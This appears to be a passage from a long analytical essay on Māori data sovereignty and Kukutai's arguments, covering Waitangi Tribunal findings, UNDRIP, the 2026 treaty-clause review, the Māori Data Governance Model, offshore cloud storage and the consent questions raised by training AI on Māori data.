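In 2021 the Tribunal was stricter than in 2011 on one point, writing that mātauranga Māori is at the heart of Māori identity and so cannot readily be balanced against trade objectives or the interests of other citizens. It also held that the Crown should not settle the matter alone, but that Māori cannot resolve data sovereignty alone either, and it left the level of protection to good-faith dialogue between them. This is closer to joint decision-making than to the authority Kukutai argues for, even for the kind of data with the best claim to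 be taonga.

### A breach without recommendations

The Tribunal found a breach but made no recommendations. It explained that the Crown's position had shifted a good deal in five years. The government had started work on a response to Wai 262, and the mediation had led to a new Māori body on trade, Ngā Toki Whakarururanga. The claimants had asked for a halt to further e-commerce negotiations until New Zealand had designed a proper system of protection. The Tribunal declined to recommend a halt, but agreed that the government should avoid fixed negotiating positions while it reviewed its digital trade policy.

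The two sides have since emphasised different parts of the report. Ngā Toki Whakarururanga's *Mātauranga Māori, Data and Digital Trade* stresses the breach and the harm of restricting Māori systems of data governance in future. MFAT's *Wai 2522 E-commerce Report* (2022), a briefing from foreign ministry officials to the trade minister, Damien O'Connor, stresses the Tribunal's doubts about whether the risks would lead to harm.

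The officials conceded the main point, that the Crown had not adequately understood what digital trade meant for Māori or done enough to find out. They proposed to acknowledge the report as useful, keep working with Māori on digital trade, write to the claimants and report back to ministers in 18 months. They saw no need for a public announcement.

The ministry paid for Māori bodies to take part in negotiations and got new wording into the digital trade chapter of the agreement with the European Union. Ngā Toki Whakarururanga acknowledged that wording but remained strongly critical of the agreement as a whole. The officials also wrote that the government would have to keep balancing Māori interests against broader New Zealand ones. That is hard to reconcile with the Tribunal's view, in the report the briefing was meant to answer, that mātauranga Māori does not lend itself to balancing.

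### UNDRIP as a second ground

The UN General Assembly adopted UNDRIP in 2007. It does not mention data, so here too Kukutai and others have to interpret a more general text.

Article 31 of UNDRIP comes closest to supporting Kukutai's argument. It gives Indigenous peoples the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, along with their intellectual property in them. Its examples include human and genetic resources, oral traditions and knowledge of plants and animals. States must take effective measures, together with Indigenous peoples, to recognise and protect these rights. The article covers many of the same subjects as Wai 262, and "control" is stronger than the Tribunal's "reasonable" protection. Like Wai 262, though, it is hard to apply to ordinary statistics, because a table of unemployment rates is not obviously cultural heritage.

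The articles on self-determination support a broader claim. Article 3 gives Indigenous peoples the right to determine their political status and pursue their own development, and article 4 adds autonomy in their internal and local affairs. An iwi that wants to plan housing or run a health service has to know how many members it has, where they live and what they need. If the state alone decides which questions to ask and who sees the answers, the iwi's autonomy is limited in practice. This argument applies even to census tables and hospital statistics, because it doesn't depend on anyone treasuring the data.

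It is less clear what the right to self-determination entitles an iwi to. An iwi might need only access to good statistics to plan a health service, while authority over everyone else's use of those statistics is a larger demand. Articles 18 and 19 of UNDRIP fall between the two. Under these articles, Indigenous peoples have a right to take part in decisions that affect their rights, and states must consult them in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them.

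In 2018 Joseph Cannataci, then the UN special rapporteur on privacy, recommended that governments and corporations recognise the inherent sovereignty of Indigenous peoples over data about them or collected from them that concern their knowledge, customs or territories. His support shows that the position has standing outside New Zealand. But a special rapporteur is an independent expert who advises the UN, and his recommendation did not add to the declaration or bind any government.

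New Zealand was one of four countries to vote against UNDRIP in 2007, with Australia, Canada and the United States. Among other things, it objected that article 19 implied an Indigenous veto over laws. In 2010 it announced its support, but described the declaration as non-binding and said that existing legal and constitutional arrangements set the limits of its engagement. The 2023 coalition agreement between the National Party and New Zealand First commits the government to the position that UNDRIP has no binding legal effect on the country.

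This is the standard description of UNDRIP itself, which is a General Assembly declaration and not a treaty that states ratify. Courts and the Waitangi Tribunal can use it to help interpret New Zealand law, but Kukutai could not enforce article 31 directly against Stats NZ in court.

### The 2026 review of treaty clauses

Since the Tribunal's findings are not generally binding either, much depends on acts of Parliament that refer to the treaty. For data, the most important is the Data and Statistics Act 2022, which governs Stats NZ. Its treaty clause recognises Māori interests in the collection and use of data, and the act requires the head of Stats NZ to engage with Māori. These provisions fall well short of recognising data as taonga, but Māori can cite them as law.

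In February 2026 Cabinet decided to change treaty clauses across a range of legislation. According to Te Ao Māori News, the review came from the same coalition agreement between National and New Zealand First, and was meant to standardise, repeal or weaken the clauses. The 18 statutes that the Tribunal later examined include the Data and Statistics Act, the Digital Identity Services Trust Framework Act 2023 and the Plant Variety Rights Act 2022. The Plant Variety Rights Act, under which a Māori committee assesses how new plant varieties affect kaitiaki relationships, is one of the few acts in which Parliament has put the ideas of Wai 262 into law.

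The Tribunal reported on the plan on 31 July 2026. It found that Cabinet had made its decisions without consulting Māori and had largely disregarded officials' advice. The Crown had therefore breached the principles of partnership, active protection and good government before any bill had passed. The Tribunal called the reforms "a significant constitutional regression" and recommended an immediate pause. It wanted no repeal or weakening of treaty clauses, and no amendments until the Crown had designed them with Māori.

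Ministers refused to stop. The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, said the aim was clarity and certainty about the Crown's obligations. That reason has some merit, because treaty clauses are worded differently from one act to another, which can lead to litigation. But the Tribunal rejected it, finding that ministers had not informed themselves of the effects of the changes. Tukaki (2026) reported in *Human Rights Commission Warns Treaty Clause Changes Could Create Legal Confusion* that the Commission had also warned that a reform meant to simplify the law might make it more confusing.

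Paul Goldsmith, the minister for treaty negotiations, confirmed that the changes would not pass before the general election in November. Chris Hipkins, the Labour leader, promised to scrap them if Labour won. Tukaki (2026) writes in *MAD END-OF-TERM TIRITI DASH* that in mid-September the government was hurrying other legislation through Parliament, and that three new bills aimed at treaty references had appeared.

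The Tribunal's future was also in question. Tukaki (2026) reported in *Waitangi Tribunal Review Still Behind Closed Doors as Election Looms* that a government review of the Tribunal's role was still unpublished in August, more than a year after ministers had announced it. ACT, another party in the coalition, campaigned on abolishing the Tribunal, according to the Otago Daily Times' *ACT reveals plan to end Waitangi Tribunal*.

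Weaker treaty clauses would not change what article 2 promised in 1840 or whether Kukutai's premises are true. But in court, a Māori group that objected to how Stats NZ used its members' data would have less statutory wording to cite, and would have to rely more on treaty principles, Tribunal reports and a UN declaration that the government can lawfully decline to follow.

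## What the argument asks of those who hold data or build AI

If a set of Māori data is a taonga, article 2 of Te Tiriti promises authority over it, and Kukutai argues that this authority belongs to iwi and hapū. Someone who ticks a consent box therefore can't agree on behalf of their hapū. Most of what Kukutai asks of agencies and companies follows from this collective authority, and much of it goes further than New Zealand law requires.

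### Why individual consent is not enough

In their 2023 privacy paper, Kukutai and colleagues accept that Māori need the same personal privacy as everyone else, but they think privacy law overlooks collective privacy, which belongs to a people as a whole and comes from its right to govern itself. They distinguish this from group privacy, which is the sum of the members' individual privacy. On this view, an iwi can have a complaint even if none of its members has one.

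Part of the argument is that companies and agencies can now sort people by behaviour or location, and treat them accordingly, without learning their names. Removing names therefore does little to protect the group, and its members can hardly object if they don't know they've been classified. DNA and genealogies are a simpler case, because anyone who shares their own also reveals something about their relatives.

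*Māori Data Governance Model* (Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of harm to a collective, though it uses the example to make a point about bad research questions. The 1991 census asked about iwi for the first time in nearly a century. In 1996 a researcher named Gould used the answers to rank the 16 largest iwi on social and economic measures. Waikato came near the bottom, which Gould put down partly to its "sullen and resentful isolation" after the Crown confiscated its land.

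Gould ranked whole iwi, so individual privacy rights were little help to anyone who objected. The example is less persuasive as an argument for collective control, because an iwi that could block Gould's article could also block an accurate one that embarrassed it.

Kukutai acknowledges that New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. The Act also has no treaty clause, and it doesn't usually require consent even for individuals' information. An agency may collect personal information that it needs for a lawful purpose connected with its work. The Privacy Commissioner must take account of cultural perspectives and can issue codes of practice, so Kukutai and her co-authors think a Māori code is possible. Without a change in the law, Kukutai wrote in 2024, the best defence against misuse "may well be Māori communities themselves".

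### Owner, guardian or partner

Authority over data could mean owning them, guarding them or having a seat on a body that makes decisions about them. An owner can normally sell or destroy them, while a kaitiaki (guardian) has to look after them for other people, including descendants. Someone with a seat may not have enough votes to change a decision.

In Metacast's *Fears that New Zealanders are losing control of their private information*, Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in data ethics, says "we don't talk about ownership, we talk about guardianship". Kukutai's definition of Māori data sovereignty mentions ownership, but her proposals mostly describe guardianship with the power to decide. In the Governance Model, Kukutai and colleagues want Māori to have authority over who else can access their information and for what purposes. A footnote adds that people who are not Māori could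 still use Māori data, on more explicit conditions. Kukutai and colleagues want Māori to do more than advise, and report that the Māori they consulted had "no appetite for yet more advisory committees".

Kukutai and her colleagues propose that iwi and hapū data go into an independent system that Māori run, and that Māori and the Crown share decisions in the government's own systems. They connect the independent system with article 2 of Te Tiriti and the shared one with article 3, which promised Māori the rights of British subjects.

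This division makes the argument easier to defend for data such as a table of traffic offences, because Māori can claim a share in decisions about the table on grounds of equal treatment, whether or not it is a taonga. Kukutai and her co-authors still make the broad claim that Māori data are taonga.

One of their proposals, which they call full repatriation, comes close to ownership. An agency would hand data back to Māori, delete its own copies, and ask permission before using the data again. They accept that this won't always be possible straight away.

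### Where the data are kept

In 2022 Kukutai, Vanessa Clark, Chris Culnane and Vanessa Teague wrote a paper on the government's use of overseas cloud services, which Te Kāhui Raraunga had commissioned. Agencies favoured these services as cheaper and more secure. The paper disputed the assumption that local services are inherently less secure, and the NZ Herald reported that it applied four principles of Māori data sovereignty to the question. The Governance Model summarises the paper's reasoning, which fits the principles roughly as follows:

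- **Control:** Who can read the data and decide what happens to them? A global provider's staff abroad can often get access even when the server is in New Zealand.
- **Jurisdiction:** Whose law applies? The American CLOUD Act lets federal law enforcement compel US technology companies to hand over data, wherever they store them.
- **Accountabilities:** Who answers for the choice? Agencies disclose too little about their decisions for Māori to judge the risks.
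- **Guardianship:** Will the data still be safe and usable for later generations? Kukutai told the Herald that the government should treat data as "an intergenerational taonga".

The paper did not call for a complete ban on offshore storage. It recommended involving Māori in system-level decisions and writing data sovereignty requirements into cloud contracts. The Governance Model adds that storage in New Zealand should be the preferred option where practicable. Kukutai objected to agencies "making these unilateral decisions" for all New Zealanders' data as well as Māori data, in RNZ's *Head in the clouds?*

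Three years later, overseas storage was still normal. In *Developments, cultural appropriation/taxation with Māori in AI and Data Governance*, Taiuru (2025) reported asking government bodies where they kept most of their data. Three named only New Zealand, 11 named only Australia, and 21 named both.

Many iwi had made the same choice. Of 85 iwi with their own web domains, 62 hosted both their email and their web content abroad, including membership databases. An iwi that picks a foreign host has still exercised authority over its data, so this doesn't contradict Kukutai, but it suggests local storage has to compete on price and convenience.

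In 2026 Te Kāhui Raraunga launched Te Pā Tūwatawata, a commercial storage network that Māori scientists and engineers built with open-source technology. Mathieson (2026) reports in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* that only the Māori who deposit data will have the keys to decrypt them. Depositors can therefore control their data without waiting for a new law. But the network cannot protect copies that others already hold, and Erena Mikaere, its principal adviser, acknowledged that others hold much of the old audio and video.

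### The Māori Data Governance Model

Te Kāhui Raraunga published the Governance Model in 2023, under an agreement between iwi leaders and Stats NZ. Kukutai was its lead author. It sets out what public agencies should do in eight areas, from training staff to classifying data. Some of the demands are quite specific:

- Before collecting new Māori data, an agency should have the explicit support of at least one Māori collective with rights in them.
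- It should get free, prior and informed consent before using or sharing Māori data, and treat consent as something that people can renegotiate.
- It should not openly publish records about individual Māori without Māori permission and oversight.
- Māori should be able to find out whether anyone is using their data to train an algorithm, and to question and influence algorithms that affect them.

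Kukutai and her co-authors also proposed a Chief Māori Data Steward who could hold agencies to account. They warned that without such authority, the Model might become mere "voluntary guidance".

West (2025), in *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand*, lists voluntary uptake among the main remaining problems and finds no enforceable mechanism for collective data rights. Taiuru found three government organisations trying to apply the Governance Model, and one of them considered it largely irrelevant to its work. Twenty-eight organisations had no staff time set aside for Māori data.

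Kukutai and her co-authors praised the government's COVID Tracer app because it kept contact records on the user's own phone. But West reports that when Sterling and colleagues audited the app with 24 criteria based on the Governance Model, it met 7, partly met 8 and failed 9. The two judgements are compatible, because good technical design doesn't determine who makes the decisions.

### Te Hiku Media's licence

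Kukutai's best example of Māori control over AI is Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster that the iwi of the far north set up more than thirty years ago to revive the Māori language. It has built a pronunciation app called Rongo, a media app for iwi radio stations, and an interface called Papa Reo that lets other software use its speech technology.

Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licences base the conditions of use on tikanga (Māori customary law). The licence for Papa Reo forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori-language text or speech. It also forbids anything inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles. Anyone who wants access must first sign a legally binding agreement.

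The licence works because Te Hiku controls data that developers want. It can refuse a developer access, and it can rely on the contract if the developer breaks the terms. But a company that copies Māori speech from elsewhere on the internet has not agreed to the licence. The clause about data sovereignty principles may also be hard to enforce, because people who support the principles disagree about what they require.

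### What iwi leaders have asked for, and what the government advises

In October 2025 Te Kāhui Raraunga published a framework for AI and Māori data. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) quotes the organisation's lead technician, Kirikowhai Mikaere, and its chair, Rāhui Papa, but does not mention Kukutai. Her clearest connection to the framework is that it adds to the Governance Model, which she and Mikaere wrote with others.

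Te Kāhui Raraunga asked the government to adopt a single AI policy with common data standards, set up an independent monitoring body and publish a register of the algorithms that agencies use. It also wanted an overhaul of the Algorithm Charter, a set of commitments that 27 agencies had signed by 2023. Under the charter, agencies should embed a Māori perspective in their algorithms, but a review of its first year found that many were unsure how to apply its principles.

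These requests don't depend much on whether data are taonga, since anyone who might face a biased algorithm could support a public register. But Papa bases the framework on Te Tiriti and Māori leadership, so a neutral regulator would meet only part of these requests.

The national AI strategy offers little support for Kukutai's argument. According to Taiuru, it mentions neither Te Tiriti nor Māori data sovereignty principles, and relies on the OECD's general principles of fairness and privacy. The government's advice to businesses is closer to Kukutai's position. Data.govt.nz's *Māori Data and AI* tells firms to avoid training AI on Māori data without explicit permission, and to consider how to protect information that belongs to whānau, hapū and iwi. It says that many Māori consider data a taonga, but does not take that position itself. Officials describe the guidance as high-level and expect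 to replace it.

### A speech model and a hospital model

Suppose an overseas company wants to train a speech model on te reo Māori recordings from an iwi radio archive. The speakers can agree to the use of their voices, and the copyright owner can license the recordings. Under Kukutai's argument, neither can consent on behalf of the hapū whose genealogies and chants were recorded. She describes the language itself as belonging to the Māori people, and no single body can consent for all of them. The company would have to negotiate with the iwi whose speakers and stories it wanted to use.

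The Crown's duty is strongest here because the language is an established taonga. On Kukutai's reading, that duty also covers private companies' use of the recordings.

Enforcement would depend on how the company got the data. If the archive had supplied them under an agreement like Te Hiku's, the archive could sue for breach of contract. If the company had copied them from the internet, the copyright owner might have a claim and an identifiable speaker might have a privacy complaint, but the iwi would have no collective privacy right. The iwi might instead base a claim on tikanga. In 2022 the High Court accepted, in a case brought by Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei, that tikanga can be a source of enforceable legal rights, though that dispute was about land.

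Suppose a public hospital trains a model on patient records that include ethnicity, to predict which patients will need urgent care. The patients could consent individually, but the law often lets an agency use information without asking them again. Collective consent is harder to arrange because the records may show that a patient is Māori but not their iwi or hapū.

Kukutai and her co-authors argue that data from Māori people remain Māori data without an ethnic label, so deleting the ethnicity field would not solve the problem. They cite a 2010 welfare ministry study of children who later became offenders. The study used no ethnic identifier but still had consequences for Māori, who were heavily over-represented in the justice system.

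A public hospital is part of the state, so treaty duties are clearly relevant. The claim to taonga status is weaker for its records than for the recordings, and the case for equal treatment matters more. The health system's ethnicity data remain less reliable for Māori, despite official protocols dating from 2004. The hospital should at least check whether its predictions are as accurate for Māori patients as for others, and involve Māori in deciding what to do if they are not.

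Māori also have more ways to challenge the hospital. A patient could complain about privacy or discrimination, and a Māori organisation could ask a court to review the decision. In the 2021 vaccination case, the High Court found that the need to protect Māori lives outweighed concerns about disclosing individuals' records. Kukutai and her co-authors think the ruling gives Māori a strong basis for obtaining Māori data that the Crown holds. But the ruling is an awkward precedent for consent, because it favoured a collective interest over individuals' control of their information.

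The case for calling the recordings taonga is stronger than the case for the hospital's data, but the hospital is easier to hold to account. The obligations Kukutai argues for are therefore hardest to enforce in one of the cases where her premises are most convincing.

### Companies that never signed Te Tiriti

Te Tiriti binds the Crown but not overseas software companies, so Kukutai wants the Crown to influence them through its powers, including regulation and procurement. The Governance Model would extend to cloud and AI suppliers that sell to government. This could influence large companies without a new law, but it wouldn't reach companies that have no government contracts. Trade rules limit some of the laws that Parliament could pass to cover them.

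Māori organisations can also bargain for themselves. Te Tumu Paeroa, the office of the Māori Trustee, reached a deal with Microsoft to bring its data back to New Zealand, with the data's owners holding the encryption keys. The negotiations took years, and a small hapū probably could not sustain them for that long. Encryption gives only limited protection, because software generally has to decrypt data before it can learn from them. An AI contract therefore needs terms on use as well as storage.

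Where there is no contract, a community can attach labels, which are digital tags that show where material came from and how the community expects others to treat it. Three iwi have applied them to a national biodiversity database. Kukutai acknowledges that the traditional knowledge labels, on which these build, are not legally enforceable. They help researchers who want to behave well, but cannot stop a company that ignores them.

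### Who speaks for the collective?

An individual may want to publish a family tree or donate DNA when their hapū would rather withhold it. Kukutai and her co-authors say in the privacy paper that collective privacy does not cancel individual privacy, but that how to balance the two is largely unresolved. The Governance Model calls for both individuals and collectives to agree, which could give each a veto in a dispute.

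Collectives can disagree too, and a national health dataset includes people from many iwi. Some of these people have several affiliations, and others have none on record. Requiring support from at least one collective is workable, but it might encourage an agency to look for the most agreeable iwi. The proposed steward, or an independent body holding data for several iwi, could reduce that risk, but either would move decisions further from the hapū on whose behalf it made them.

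Taiuru makes the related criticism that researchers often lead the Governance Model and similar frameworks, and that these frameworks lack accountability to communities. Kukutai and her co-authors can reply that iwi leaders and Māori organisations helped to set the Model's direction at meetings in 2020, but those participants were mostly leaders and experts, so this only partly answers the criticism. Taiuru would instead have iwi and Māori organisations create their own rules, which fits rangatiratanga well but would leave a national agency with dozens of sets of rules to follow.

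### Could restriction leave Māori worse off?

AI systems tend to work badly for people who are missing from their training data. If the hospital left Māori patients out, its predictions for them would probably get worse. Speech products might not work for Māori speakers if the companies making them could not use Māori recordings.

Kirikowhai Mikaere says that Māori data sovereignty is "really not about restriction", and the Governance Model's footnote on access supports that. Te Hiku has shown that Māori can build language tools under their own rules. Waatea News' *Māori-Led AI* reports on a newer project, in which a Māori-led partnership with Te Puna Ora o Mataatua plans to explore uses of AI in health and housing.

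For the hospital, this reply is convincing if Māori govern the model by setting conditions and checking results. Withholding records would do more harm. For language, the reply has a real drawback, because a small broadcaster has far less money than the companies it competes with. Taiuru already considers generative AI very good at te reo Māori, though with a dialect of its own. Erena Mikaere warns that AI answers about the Māori world are not always correct. Refusing access now may do little to keep the language out of these systems, but it would leave Māori with less influence over how the systems use it.

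### Data inside a trained model

If the iwi in the radio example later withdraws its consent, the company can return the recordings and delete its copies, but the speech model will still work. Training has adjusted the numbers inside the model, and perhaps no one could identify any part of it as the iwi's data and hand that part back.

Authority over the recordings does not automatically include authority over the speech model. If the model is closer to the "taonga-derived works" of Wai 262 than to a taonga work, the iwi could object to an offensive use but could not stop the company from selling the model.

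The practical answer is to agree on terms before training begins, because an iwi has much less to bargain with once its recordings have been used to train someone else's model. A contract can limit what the company does with the finished model, require it to share the benefits, or oblige it to retire the model if consent ends. Te Hiku has an even stronger position with Papa Reo, because it controls the technology as well as the terms of access.
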